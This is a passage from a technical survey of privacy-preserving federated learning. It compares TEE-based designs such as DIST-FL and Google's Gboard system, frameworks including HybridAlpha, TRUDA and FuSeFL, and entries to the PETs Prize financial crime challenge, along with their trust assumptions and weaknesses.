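If the operator loads an old state, the records name auditors who have already signed once, and the honest ones refuse to sign again.

Dishonest auditors may sign two versions of the same round, so the TEE must require enough signatures. Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough if 10% of the clients are corrupt and another 10% of those available drop out. The chance of a privacy failure over 10,000 rounds with ten million clients is then at most one in 100 million. With these figures, the TEE could require at least 86 signatures. Two versions would then need 172 signatures, so at least 43 of the 129 auditors would have to sign both, although only about 13 are likely to be corrupt. The round can also go ahead if 43 auditors drop out.

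The work for each client is small. A client acting as auditor receives about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes. A training run of 10,000 rounds needs 1.29 million audits, so an average client would do about one audit every eight runs.

However, the calculation assumes that a key authority certifies a list of clients, at most 10% of whom are corrupt. If the operator can register millions of fake phones, choosing auditors at random does not help. The design also assumes that nobody can break into the TEE, because an attacker who can alter the program's behaviour can skip the signature check.

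Checking an attestation is complicated for an ordinary phone, so Takagi and Hasegawa suggest leaving it to an outside service such as Intel's. This would make the app simpler, but one company could then mislead every auditor at once.

### Several TEEs instead of one

The operator still controls the network connection even if rollback is prevented. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, showed how an operator could damage a model by withholding some clients' updates from a TEE. In one test, they assumed that the operator knew which clients had pictures of trucks. The operator shut those clients out, and the resulting model recognised only 12.5% of trucks. In another test, the operator admitted 20 clients per round instead of 50, and the model's overall accuracy was 72% instead of 86.6%.

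DIST-FL replaces the single TEE with $2f+1$ servers, each with its own TEE, and withstands up to $f$ malicious operators:

1. The servers agree on a random number and use it to draw the same list of clients, so no operator can choose them.
2. The clients send in encrypted updates. One server, the leader for that round, publishes a list of those it has received.
3. The other servers send it any updates that it lacks. It may continue only after $f+1$ servers have confirmed that nothing is missing.
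4. The leader's TEE combines the updates and enters the encrypted result in a ledger that all the servers share. Nobody can then replace it with the result of a second run.

With nine servers, at most $f = 4$ may be dishonest. The leader needs five confirmations, so at least one comes from an honest server. DIST-FL raised the share of trucks recognised to 84%, and the attack that reduced the number of clients no longer had a noticeable effect.

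Training took about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 with a single TEE. A version that used secure multi-party computation instead of TEEs had reached only 39% accuracy when the researchers stopped it after 2,097 seconds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this slower method is more secure because it does not depend on hardware.

DIST-FL makes sense for the twelve hospitals, which could each run a server and withstand five dishonest members. It offers less to a phone maker, because if one company owns all the servers, assuming that most operators are honest is no more convincing than assuming that two servers won't collude. Client auditing suits the phone maker better, because it needs only one server and relies on people outside the company.

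Neither design helps if the chips fail. The DIST-FL prototype ran entirely on Intel's technology, so a single flaw could have affected every server. FLUTE, as described earlier, treats the chip maker as a possible adversary and combines chips from several makers. *TeeDAO* (2026) does this by splitting a secret into shares and letting users decide which types of TEE may hold them. Combining makers improves security only if decryption requires shares from chips of different makers. If any one of three makers' chips can decrypt the data alone, an attacker can pick the weakest, and the system is less secure than with a single maker.

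### Google's newer Gboard system

Google's newer Gboard system trains on the phones' encrypted examples inside TEEs from AMD and Intel. Eichner and colleagues' 2024 design, on which it builds, considers what each party might do wrong:

| Party | Possible misconduct | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the training program | Writes a program that reveals individual data | The log makes the program public before phones upload anything |
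| Author of the access policy, which states what may happen to the data | Permits too little noise | The policy is public, and nobody can change it after the upload |
| Author of the system's own software | Builds in a back door | Anyone can read the code and compile it |
| Operator | Repeats a calculation, or mixes one real phone with fake ones | A record of past runs; noise that protects a phone even if all the others are fake |
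| Owner of the data centre | Reads memory or alters programs | The TEE, except against physical attacks, side channels and flaws in the chip |
| Chip maker | Helps the operator to fake attestations | None; Cheu and colleagues assume that the two are independent and do not collude |

Because Google wrote the software and runs the service, it is especially important that the chip maker is separate from Google. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works or nobody has compromised the rest of the system. This is reassuring for users who worry about an intruder, but users who distrust Google itself are protected only by the hardware and the public log.

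A *key service*, which itself runs in a group of TEEs, links each upload to an approved program:

1. Google enters the key service's software and the access policy in the public log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. A phone obtains an encryption key from the key service. It checks the attestation and makes sure that both entries are in the log.
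3. The phone encrypts its examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them to ordinary storage.
4. The operator later starts the training program in a TEE, which sends its attestation to the key service.
5. The key service compares the attestation with the policy, and releases the decryption key only if they match.
6. The TEE trains the model and adds noise. To release a result, it must update the key service's record of what it has already released.

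The record in the last step prevents rollback. The key service keeps it in the same memory as the decryption keys, so an operator who restarts the service to erase the record also destroys the keys. The data then becomes unreadable and cannot be used for a second run.

The key service also makes checking easier for the phones, because each phone has to verify only one server. That server later verifies all the others, including any that Google starts after the phone uploads its data.

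### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Experts can read the training program in the log and check that it adds noise before releasing anything. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, the company has also published the rest of the server software for a related system that analyses how people use AI features. Under an example policy in Daly and colleagues' paper, the program does not run if the total privacy loss would exceed 0.58, in the unit related to epsilon used earlier. Outsiders can verify this limit, but not necessarily the lower privacy loss of a particular run.

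Operators can supply settings and secret data-processing rules while the program is running. Experts can't see these, but they can check that the program's use of them preserves the privacy guarantee.

Outsiders cannot verify that Google deletes data on time. The decryption keys expire (after 30 days in one of the paper's examples), but the key service relies on a clock that the operator controls. Phones would refuse to upload if the clock were badly wrong, which gives the operator a reason to keep it accurate, but outsiders cannot check that the operator does so.

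The log also cannot replace trust in the phone's own software. Google supplies the keyboard app, so users must either trust the app to check the log and upload only what the policy describes, or find someone who can inspect it.

The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. If the system hid this selection, Daly and colleagues could prove a stronger privacy guarantee with the same amount of noise, because an attacker would not know whose data had influenced which version of the model. They suggest hiding the selection by shuffling the uploads or fetching more than the program needs.

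The measured results for Gboard favour the newer system:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to the Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days of training | 17.8 million, collected in about six days |
| Training time for the English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy loss of the English model | 0.641 | 0.215 |

The earlier comparison of the two English models found no significant difference in how well people typed. In the Japanese run, most of the available phones that the older system missed never received work, because the server picked a limited group for each round. Another 6.5 million received work but never finished it, for example because someone unplugged them. In the newer system, phones upload independently, and preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model, so interruptions rarely stop them.

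The results come from small models. The largest so far has 10 million weights, and the experiments ran on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment. They also tested only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist.

### Should phones upload raw examples?

Google's choice conflicts with the advice in Avent and colleagues' 2019 survey, although Bonawitz, Kairouz and McMahan worked on both the survey and the 2024 design. The advice follows from the survey's principle of privacy in depth, which favours combining protections. If a server that takes part in a secure multi-party computation runs inside a TEE, for instance, privacy can survive the failure of either the cryptography's assumptions or the hardware, though not both. By the same reasoning, the survey strongly prefers sending updates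 to a TEE over sending raw examples:

| What the phones send | What an attacker who breaks the TEE obtains |
|---|---|
| Individual updates | Updates, from which it may be possible to reconstruct some text |
| Encrypted training examples | The text itself |
| Updates hidden by secure aggregation | Only a total, if the cryptography's assumptions hold |

The amount of data exposed matters as well as its type. If a TEE collected updates for one round of the older system's size, an attacker who broke into it would get 6,500 updates. The newer system collected examples from 17.8 million phones before training began, and an attacker who obtained the decryption keys before they expired could read all of those examples.

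Daly and colleagues chose raw examples partly because training on phones limits the size of the model and fails whenever a phone becomes unavailable. Collecting the data first also allows the more even scheduling described earlier, so a given privacy guarantee needs less noise. It also puts the whole calculation in one place, where outsiders can check it. Secure aggregation alone does not allow such checks, and a malicious server can defeat it with fake clients.

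Events since 2024 have strengthened the case for the survey's advice. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks partly because these required "a very high degree of sophistication". About 18 months later, Chuang and colleagues presented a physical attack that cost less than $1,000. Unless a key service accepts only particular machines, a forged attestation could, in principle, cause it to give decryption keys to a program outside any TEE, and nothing unusual would appear in the log.

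But the advice concerns only what happens when the hardware fails. While it works, the newer system protects users better than the older one did, because Google can no longer secretly change the server's program or weaken the noise by adding fake clients. The choice therefore depends on whether Google's older server was more likely to have been misused unnoticed than the newer one is to have someone with access break the security of its chips, and nobody has published a good estimate of either risk.

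Another group at Google has followed the survey's advice more closely. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system for measuring how well Android's safety features work. As in Willow, the server adds up encrypted contributions and a committee, here made up of phones, helps decrypt the total. The system also adds noise to the total. The server's part runs inside a TEE, so outsiders can check the program. Individual data stays encrypted even there, so a compromised chip would not be enough to expose anyone's data.

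This protection currently works for sums, and Gascón and Raykova are still looking for ways to extend it to other calculations. Training a model takes many rounds, and each update depends on the latest version of the model. To get the same protection for Gboard, phones would again have to compute updates themselves and be available at the right time. This would bring back the limits on model size and the missed rounds that Daly and colleagues wanted to avoid. For simple statistics, where a phone can send one number and disconnect, there is little reason to upload raw data to a TEE.

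## How do published frameworks combine the tools, and what do they assume?

No single tool counters every threat on a designer's list, so researchers build frameworks that combine several. Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, warn that mechanisms can have weaknesses where they meet that their individual designers did not anticipate. Several of the four frameworks below have such weaknesses. All four are for horizontal federations. The first three appeared between 2018 and 2021, and researchers have since revised or replaced them. The fourth dates from 2025.

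### Less noise when enough parties are honest

*A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Truex, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the server is honest-but-curious. The parties that hold the data may break the protocol to learn about one another, and may collude among themselves or with the server, but the paper assumes that at least $t$ of the $n$ parties are honest and do not collude. People who use the finished model may also try to extract data from it.

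The framework combines record-level differential privacy with threshold encryption, a form of homomorphic encryption in which each party holds a piece of the decryption key. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends each party a query. For a neural network, it asks for the weights after one pass over the party's data. For a decision tree, it asks how many records meet a certain condition.
2. Each party computes its answer, adds noise, encrypts the result and sends it to the server.
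3. The server adds up the encrypted answers, which it cannot read.
4. It sends the encrypted total to $n-t+1$ parties, and each of them partly decrypts it.
5. The server combines these partial results into the noisy total and updates the model.

At most $n-t$ parties collude, so they are always one short of the number needed to decrypt anything.

Encryption also allows the parties to add less noise, because the server never sees a single answer. If privacy requires noise with variance $V$ on the total, each party adds noise with variance

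$$\frac{V}{t-1}$$

Dividing by $t-1$ instead of $t$ leaves enough noise even if one of the honest parties subtracts its own. With ten parties, this gives:

| Honest parties ($t$) | Each party adds | Noise in the total | Parties needed to decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $V/9$ | $1.1\,V$ | 1 |
| 6 | $V/5$ | $2\,V$ | 5 |
| 5 | $V/4$ | $2.5\,V$ | 6 |
| 2 | $V$ | $10\,V$ | 9 |

With only two honest parties, each has to add as much noise as if it trusted nobody. With ten, the noise is close to the minimum, but any single party can decrypt alone. If one of the ten is disloyal, it can decrypt every answer for the server, and each answer carries only a ninth of the required noise variance. One disloyal party therefore defeats both the encryption and the noise, which is the opposite of the privacy in depth that Avent and colleagues recommend.

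Truex and colleagues tested the framework on handwritten digits, with ten parties and no collusion. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| Epsilon | Pooled data with noise | Truex and colleagues' framework | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

The framework helps most when the guarantee is strong. The table also indicates how much damage a disloyal party could do. Raising epsilon from 0.5 to 2 halved the standard deviation of the noise, and raising it to 8 halved it again. An answer with a ninth of the variance at 0.5 has a third of the standard deviation, so its epsilon would be between 2 and 8.

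These guarantees are less certain than they look. The formula works for a single noisy sum, such as the counts for a decision tree. But in the digit test, each party takes about 100 noisy training steps before the server adds anything up, and every step depends on the noise in the earlier ones. The paper applies the formula here without a separate proof. Designers also usually keep $\delta$ far below one divided by the number of training records, but in another experiment, with 6,000 records, it was 0.0059, about 35 times that value.

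Encrypting one number took about 1.1 milliseconds and decrypting it took 7.1. Processed one at a time, the digit network's 118,110 weights would need over two minutes of encryption per party and 14 minutes of decryption each round. Truex and colleagues point out that a computer can process the weights in parallel.

The framework does not address poisoning. The server cannot inspect an encrypted answer, so a party that sends false weights would go unnoticed until the model got worse.

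Later papers kept noise sharing but changed the cryptography. Kairouz and colleagues combined noise sharing with secure aggregation, and several of the original researchers tried to remove the slow decryption step.

### A key that reveals only the average

*HybridAlpha* (Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2019) replaced threshold encryption with functional encryption. A functional key reveals only the result of one chosen calculation on the encrypted data, such as the average of eight updates, whereas an ordinary decryption key reveals the whole message.

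The trust map includes a key authority that creates these keys and that everyone trusts completely. Xu and colleagues suggest that a central bank could do this for banks, and a consulting firm for other industries. The framework assumes that the server is honest-but-curious and that fewer than half of the clients collude. It does not cover attacks that stop the training or poison the model.

A round needs only one message from each client:

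1. Before training starts, the authority gives every client an encryption key. It also prepares spare keys for clients that join later.
2. The server asks the clients to train.
3. Each client trains, adds its share of the noise, encrypts its update and sends it.
4. When at least $t$ clients have answered, the server asks the authority for a key to their average.
5. The authority checks that the average covers at least $t$ clients and gives them all equal weight, then issues the key.
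6. The server decrypts the average and updates the model.

The check in step 5 stops the server from requesting the "average" of one client. It also rules out the weighting in ordinary FedAvg, so the three hospitals from the earlier example would get 6.33 days instead of 5.2. They could avoid this by encrypting their total days (10, 12 and 30) and their patient counts (1, 3 and 6) separately. The server would then decrypt averages of 17.33 and 3.33, and dividing the first by the second gives 5.2.

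A more serious problem is that the authority checks each request on its own, and the keys do not expire. Suppose all ten clients answer in round 1, and the server gets a key for the average of ten. In round 2, client 7 is offline, so the server gets a key for the average of the other nine. Both requests are legitimate. But the second key also works on the messages from round 1. If the two averages for that round are 5.0 and 4.5, the server calculates

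$$10 \cdot 5.0 - 9 \cdot 4.5 = 9.5$$

and has client 7's value, protected only by that client's small share of the noise. The server has followed the protocol throughout, so this attack lies within the paper's own threat model.

Xu and colleagues report that HybridAlpha reduced training time by 68% and data transfer by 92% on average compared with existing cryptographic systems, with models of the same quality. For the network with 118,110 weights and ten clients, the main steps took:

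| | Encryption by each client | Decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryption | 36 seconds | 89 seconds |
| HybridAlpha | 4 seconds | 31 seconds |

The experiments ran on one machine and left out network delays. They also set $t$ to 5, although the paper requires more than half of the clients to be honest, which means at least 6 of 10.

An implementation shortcut may have made the encryption much weaker. Secure encryption needs a fresh random number for every weight, but Xu and colleagues used one for a whole block, so in the scheme as they describe it, every weight in the block has the same mask. Dividing one encrypted weight by another cancels the mask, and the server can look up the difference between the two weights in the table it uses for normal decryption. The server could therefore work out the client's whole block except for one unknown number added to every weight. If the code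 works as described, Xu and colleagues measured the speed of a less secure system than the one in the security analysis.

*DeTrust-FL* (2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, removes the key authority. The clients agree beforehand on who will take part in each round, then create the decryption key together. This lets them control which averages the server can read, and is meant to prevent attacks that isolate one client. The framework still does not cover poisoning.

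Removing the authority that holds the keys can take a lot of computing power. *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026) compares a decentralised form of functional encryption with a modern form of homomorphic encryption. With the functional encryption, clients took over 3,000 times as long to encrypt their updates, and combining and decrypting the updates took over 20 times as long. HybridAlpha's speed thus depended partly on trusting one organisation with all the keys.

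### Splitting and shuffling updates

*Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2021) avoids heavy cryptography by giving each server only part of every update. Its system, TRUDA, is for federations of institutions and assumes that the servers are honest-but-curious, that intruders may break into them, and that the clients are benign and never collude. It also assumes that everyone trusts AMD (which makes the TEEs), an attestation server that checks the TEEs, and a server that issues the key for shuffling.

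TRUDA relies on the fact that an average treats each position in the model separately. A server can average the third weight of every update without knowing the others, or even knowing that it is the third. A round has the following steps:

1. Before training, the attestation server checks the TEE in which each aggregator runs. The clients check that they are talking to these aggregators.
2. The clients agree on a secret map that assigns each position in the model to one aggregator.
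3. After training, each client splits its update according to the map and shuffles the numbers within each part. All clients use the same order, which changes every round.
4. Each aggregator averages the parts it receives and returns the result.
5. The clients undo the shuffling and put the parts back together.

Suppose hospital A's update is (4, −2, 1, 3) and hospital B's is (2, 0, 7, 1). The first aggregator handles positions 1 and 3, the second handles positions 2 and 4, and the shuffling reverses each part:

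| | From A | From B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aggregator | (1, 4) | (7, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Second aggregator | (3, −2) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |

The hospitals reverse the parts again and join them to get (3, −1, 4, 2), exactly the average a single server would have given them.

To test the protection, Cheng and colleagues ran three known attacks that reconstruct images from updates. Two recovered recognisable versions of 67% and 84% of 1,000 small images when given the whole update in the right order. They recovered none when given only 60% of the update, or all of it in shuffled order. The third attack also failed. The researchers had let the attackers query the complete model, which the real aggregators could not do.

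But these attacks need the numbers in their original order, so their failure does not show that an attack designed for shuffled updates would fail too. Shuffling leaves the values unchanged. In the earlier example of a 62-year-old patient, the gradients were −31, −70, −1.5 and −0.5. An aggregator with all four in random order could try each as the bias gradient and divide the others by it, and only −0.5 gives whole numbers (62, 140 and 3). A real model has far too many weights for such simple guessing, but TRUDA does not prove that a cleverer method is impossible.

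The secrets also need better protection than the paper gives them. Every client knows the map and the shuffling key, so one disloyal hospital could give them to an attacker who has broken into the aggregators. The paper also suggests generating the map from random numbers published by a service called League of Entropy. Anyone who knew which published number the clients used could rebuild the map.

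TRUDA usually made training 4 to 45% slower than an unprotected system:

| Task | Clients | Unprotected | TRUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10 rounds | 4 | 54 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Small photographs, 30 rounds | 4 | 157 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Small photographs, 30 rounds | 8 | 477 seconds | 499 seconds |
| Scanned documents, 30 rounds | 8 | 2.46 hours | 2.85 hours |

The accuracy of the final models differed by up to 5 percentage points, sometimes in TRUDA's favour. Splitting and shuffling cannot change an average, so these differences probably come from random variation between runs. All three aggregators ran on one machine, so the tests did not include independent operators in different places.

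Like the other frameworks, TRUDA does not cover poisoning. Cheng and colleagues say that TRUDA can use the median or Krum without changes, but they tested the median and not Krum. The claim is true of the median, which treats each position in an update separately, but Krum compares whole updates. If each aggregator applied Krum to its own part of the updates, the first might pick hospital A and the second hospital B, producing a mixture that no hospital had sent.

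The same team later developed the design into a system called *DeTA* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2024) and widened the threat model to include attackers who actively manipulate the aggregation. The team still trusts the clients and excludes both poisoning and collusion. The 2025 attacks on AMD's newest processors make the splitting and shuffling more important, because these may be the only protections left once an attacker has broken the TEEs.

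### Training in pairs

In the first three frameworks, clients receive the model and train it normally. *FuSeFL* hides the model from them too, because its owner may regard it as a trade secret. It assumes that the clients and one of the two servers are honest-but-curious, that the other server is trusted, and that the servers do not collude with each other or with the clients. The other parties trust the model's owner only to coordinate training. The framework also assumes that clients in a pair cannot collude, because they do not know each other's identity.

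Like ELSA, the framework uses secret sharing, which splits each number into two random-looking shares. A round works as follows:

1. The trusted server divides the clients into pairs.
2. Each server holds one share of the model. One client in the pair receives the first share, and the other client receives the second.
3. Each client splits its data into two shares, keeps one and sends the other to its partner through the trusted server.
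4. The partners train the model together on the shares, without seeing the model or each other's data.
5. Each returns its share of the new model to the server that supplied the old one.
6. The servers average the shares they receive from all the pairs.

The pair can train one model on the first client's data and then on the second's, or train two models at the same time and average them. In a test with 16 clients and a simple digit classifier, the first method was slower but reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for the second. Training on all the data without federated learning reached 98%.

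The paper reports that training with about 16,000 clients is up to 13 times as fast as with AriaNN-FL, an earlier system in which one server trains jointly with every client. Pairs of clients can all train at once, whereas AriaNN-FL's server must take clients in batches. But the researchers used a single machine with four processor cores, so the figures cannot come from a run with 16,000 separate clients. Sending messages through the trusted server also doubled the communication time.

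*FuSeFL* does not cover poisoning, and its secrecy makes poisoning harder to notice. The twelve hospitals in the earlier example protect themselves by testing each new model on their own patients, but they could not do this under *FuSeFL* because none of them ever sees a complete model. The framework also adds no noise, so people who can query the finished model may still be able to tell whether a particular patient was in the training data.

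### Can paired clients find each other?

Two partners who combine their shares have the whole model, so its secrecy depends on the assumption that partners cannot identify each other.

The way they multiply numbers makes this assumption doubtful. Suppose they need to multiply a hidden data value $x = 10$ by a hidden weight $y = 3$, calculating modulo 100. They use random numbers prepared in advance, $a = 37$ and $b = 85$, and their product $c = 45$. Neither partner knows these numbers, because each has only one share of each. The partners then reveal two masked values to each other:

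$$E = x - a = 73, \qquad F = y - b = 18$$

Each can now calculate its share of the result, since

$$xy = EF + Fa + Eb + c = 30 \pmod{100}$$

The partners can't learn anything about $x$ and $y$ from the masked values, but both see the same 73 and 18. A real system uses much larger numbers and performs millions of multiplications, so no other pair would see the same list. Two clients who want to collude can compare their lists after each round, by email for example, and know they were partners if the lists match.

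Anonymous routing can't prevent this, because the calculation works only if both partners have the same $E$ and $F$. The clients only need to pool what they have seen, which colluding honest-but-curious parties can do without breaking the protocol.

The framework forms new pairs in every round to make collusion harder, but this gives two colluding clients more chances to meet. With 16 clients and random pairs, the chance that a particular two are partners at least once in ten rounds is

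$$1 - \left(\frac{14}{15}\right)^{10} \approx 50\%$$

If three clients collude, the chance that two of them meet rises to 89%. If the server avoids repeating pairs, every client has met every other after 15 rounds.

The trusted server also gives each possible pair a risk score based on facts such as shared ownership, and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total score. This can keep two hospitals in the same chain apart, but not two that have a secret agreement. It can also make partners easier to guess. Suppose A and B have the same owner, C and D are in the same industry group, and all other pairs carry little risk. Anyone who knows this can conclude that A's partner is either C or D. According to the paper, the pairing relies only on fixed information about the clients. If the scores never change, the server may keep choosing the same pairs, which would defeat the purpose of forming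 new ones.

Groups of three, which the paper suggests as an extension, would not solve the problem. The protocols it names for them require an honest majority, so two colluding members would be enough to break their security.

Anonymity still has some value because a client without an accomplice does not know whom to approach, and would have to ask several others and risk being reported. But the framework cannot stop clients who have already agreed to collude. The assumption recorded in its trust map should therefore be that clients *will not* collude, which a contract might support, rather than that they cannot.

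The trust map also omits whoever prepares the random numbers. A party that knows $a$ and sees $E$ can add the two to get $x$. The trusted server already passes on the clients' messages, so if it also prepared the random numbers, it could read all the data and model values that the clients multiply.

### What "secure" means in each framework

| | Truex and colleagues | Xu and colleagues (HybridAlpha) | Cheng and colleagues (TRUDA) | *FuSeFL* |
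|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | At least $t$ honest; the others may collude and break the protocol to learn data | Curious; fewer than half collude | Trusted | Curious; partners cannot collude |
| Servers | One, curious; may collude with clients | One, curious; may collude with clients | Several, curious; intruders may break in | One trusted, one curious; no collusion |
| Other trusted parties | Whoever hands out the pieces of the key | Key authority | Chip maker, attestation server, source of the shuffling key | Model's owner (to coordinate training), whoever prepares the random numbers |
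| Tools | Threshold encryption, noise | Functional encryption, noise | TEEs, splitting, shuffling | Secret sharing, anonymous routing |
| Who sees the model during training | Server and clients | Server and clients | Clients | Nobody |
| Meaning of "secure" | The server learns only noisy totals, and the model reveals little about any record | The same, if the key authority is honest | No aggregator has a complete update in the right order | Nobody sees another party's data, any update or the model during training |
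| Who could still read a client's update | The server with $n-t+1$ clients | The server with the authority, or alone with keys from different rounds | Someone who breaks every TEE and has one client's help | The two servers together, though only combined with the partner's |

Truex et al. and Xu et al. both treat a drug company that receives the finished model as a possible attacker, but the other two frameworks add no noise to protect against it. Only the fourth framework helps a model owner who fears that clients will steal the model. None of the four stops a client from planting a backdoor, and Chen et al. found the same gap in most software platforms.

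These differences matter to the twelve hospitals, who fear that the cloud company and one hospital may pool what they see. In the framework of Truex and colleagues, the hospitals could set $t$ to 11. Decrypting anything would then require two hospitals, and every hospital would add a tenth of the required noise. HybridAlpha also allows for this collusion in principle, but the hospitals would need a trusted key authority and a way to stop old keys from working in later rounds. In TRUDA, the colluding hospital could hand over the map and the shuffling key, leaving only the TEEs to protect the others. The fourth framework assumes that servers and clients do not collude. If the hospital held one share of the model and the cloud company ran the server with the other, they could combine the shares and recover the model immediately.

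Reported speeds such as "13 times as fast" and "40% slower" do not show which framework takes less time, because each paper compares its framework with a different alternative. TRUDA is slower than a system with no protection. HybridAlpha is faster than two systems that have no key authority. The framework that uses pairs of clients is faster than a system that also performs all the training on hidden data, which is far more work than adding up hidden updates.

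Different trust assumptions explain some of the differences in running time. TRUDA needed 76 seconds for ten complete rounds of digit training with four clients. With ten clients, HybridAlpha's encryption and decryption alone would take almost six minutes for ten rounds. But TRUDA's aggregators work with unencrypted numbers, which is acceptable only if the trusted execution environments (TEEs) remain secure or no client reveals the secrets.

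Even for the same method, reported times can differ widely. Based on Truex and colleagues' measurements, threshold encryption of the digit network would take 129 seconds per client if the computer handled one weight at a time. Xu and colleagues reimplemented the method for their comparison and measured 36 seconds. The corresponding decryption times are 840 and 89 seconds. Differences in hardware and programming can be as large as the advantage claimed for a new framework, so comparing two frameworks fairly requires running both on the same machines, with the same model and against the same attackers.

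## How did different teams derive defences from the same threat profile?

In 2022 and 2023, the UK and US governments ran a prize challenge that came close to a fair comparison of privacy designs. The combined prize pool was $1.6 million, according to NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies). In the financial crime track, every team received the same description of the parties and threats and had to produce a working system. Other teams then attacked the best entries.

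### SWIFT and the banks

The track concerned SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT sees the sender, recipient, amount and time of each payment, but not the flags that banks attach to accounts, for example to mark them as frozen, newly opened or under monitoring. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* asked for a model that would help SWIFT identify anomalous payments by learning from both kinds of data, without either side seeing the other's.

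This federation is partly vertical, because SWIFT and the banks hold different facts about the same payments, and partly horizontal, because the banks hold the same kind of record about different customers.

All the data was synthetic, with about four million rows covering roughly a month of payments among 50 institutions. SWIFT generated the payments from simple statistical distributions that shared no properties with its real traffic, so a high score is weak evidence that a system would catch real fraud. The organisers planned tests with one SWIFT node and between one and ten bank nodes. They simulated all the nodes on a single machine, as DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* explains.

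Accuracy was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks anomalous payments above normal ones.

### The threat profile

The brief's threat profile covered the following points:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| SWIFT's sensitive data | Personal information about payers and recipients, including account numbers, names, addresses and group membership; transaction identifiers and times |
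| Banks' sensitive data | The same kinds of personal information, and the account flags |
| Who must not learn it | Any other party, including SWIFT, the other banks and outsiders |
| Protection during training | Nobody may see another party's raw data or reconstruct sensitive information from its updates |
| Protection during use | Nobody may infer sensitive training data from the finished model for as long as it is in service |
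| Adversaries | Aggregators and clients, ranging from honest-but-curious to malicious |
| Attacks | Mainly inference of membership and personal attributes; also known security weaknesses and any new attack that a team's own design makes possible |

The organisers considered the institutions themselves trustworthy. But they included malicious parties because a bank might rent machines from an untrusted cloud company, or an intruder might break into one or more banks. Each team had to state which threat models it considered and what else it assumed.

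The threat profile did not specify how much of the range from curious to malicious behaviour a system had to withstand, or which parties might collude. These were large gaps that the teams had to fill.

The threat profile also contained a conflict that no tool could fully resolve. SWIFT was supposed to learn which payments were anomalous, but this depended partly on account flags that SWIFT was not supposed to learn. If SWIFT's own model rates a payment as normal and the joint model rates it as anomalous, the recipient's account probably has a flag. Asif, Min and colleagues, in *U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, call this leakage inevitable. Arora, Beams and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation*, call it inherent in the task. Both papers describe entries to the challenge.

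### ScarletPets: a shared key and no extra party

ScarletPets, Asif and colleagues' team from Rutgers University, won first prize in the US. It assumed that SWIFT and the banks were honest-but-curious and that nobody colluded, so it needed no helper between them.

The design uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether an item is on a list without storing the item itself. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding an account sets a few bits to 1, at positions that depend on the account's details. If one account sets positions 2 and 5 and another sets positions 3 and 5, an eight-bit filter becomes 01101000. An account that maps to positions 2 and 3 would now wrongly appear to be on the list, so real filters are much longer.

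For the challenge, the system worked as follows:

1. The banks agree on a secret key that SWIFT does not know.
2. Each bank uses the key to turn the details of every valid, unflagged account into a code, and enters the codes in its filter.
3. SWIFT merges the banks' filters by setting a position to 1 if any bank has a 1 there.
4. For each payment, SWIFT sends a scrambled version of both accounts' details to the bank that sent the payment. The bank returns the matching codes.
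5. SWIFT looks up the codes in the merged filter, adds the answers to its own data and trains a classifier by itself. It adds noise to sensitive features, such as how often someone makes payments.

In the team's own tests with four banks, the score rose from 0.91 with SWIFT's data alone to 0.97 with the filter. The federated version scored about the same as a centralised one. SWIFT's part took 17 minutes. Each bank's part took less than a minute because the banks do not train anything.

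Asif and colleagues also prove that the protocol reveals no more than an ideal helper would. But their ideal helper tells SWIFT whether each account in a payment is missing from the list of valid, unflagged accounts. An account may be missing because it has a flag or because the payment contained a misspelt name, and SWIFT can't tell which. The team argues that SWIFT already learns this much when a payment fails. That may be true of failed payments, but the proof shows only that SWIFT learns no more about flags than the team decided to allow.

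The common key is another weakness because, if one bank gives it to SWIFT, SWIFT can test any account details it can guess, including those of accounts that have never appeared in a payment. SWIFT can also try corrected spellings to find out whether an account is missing from the list because it was flagged or because its details were misspelled. The paper suggests that threshold homomorphic encryption could relax the assumption about collusion, but the entry did not include it.

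A malicious bank could also poison the classifier with a false filter. Asif and colleagues leave this problem and bank dropouts to future work.

### Visa Research: two possible updates and an aggregator

In their entry, Arora and colleagues at Visa Research also assumed that every party was honest-but-curious, but they allowed parties to collude. Any group could pool what its members saw, unless it included both SWIFT and a new party called the aggregator.

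SWIFT does not know whether the recipient's account is flagged, so it calculates two updates for each payment, one for each case. The bank then selects the right one through *oblivious transfer*, a cryptographic method that lets it receive one of two messages without SWIFT learning which, and without the bank seeing the other.

In an example for one weight, calculated modulo 100, SWIFT's update is +4 if the account is normal and +9 if it has a flag. SWIFT subtracts a random mask of 30 from both, which gives 74 and 79. The account has a flag, so the bank picks 79 and forwards it to the aggregator. For a second payment, the updates are +2 and +6 and the mask is 55. That account is normal, so its bank forwards 47.

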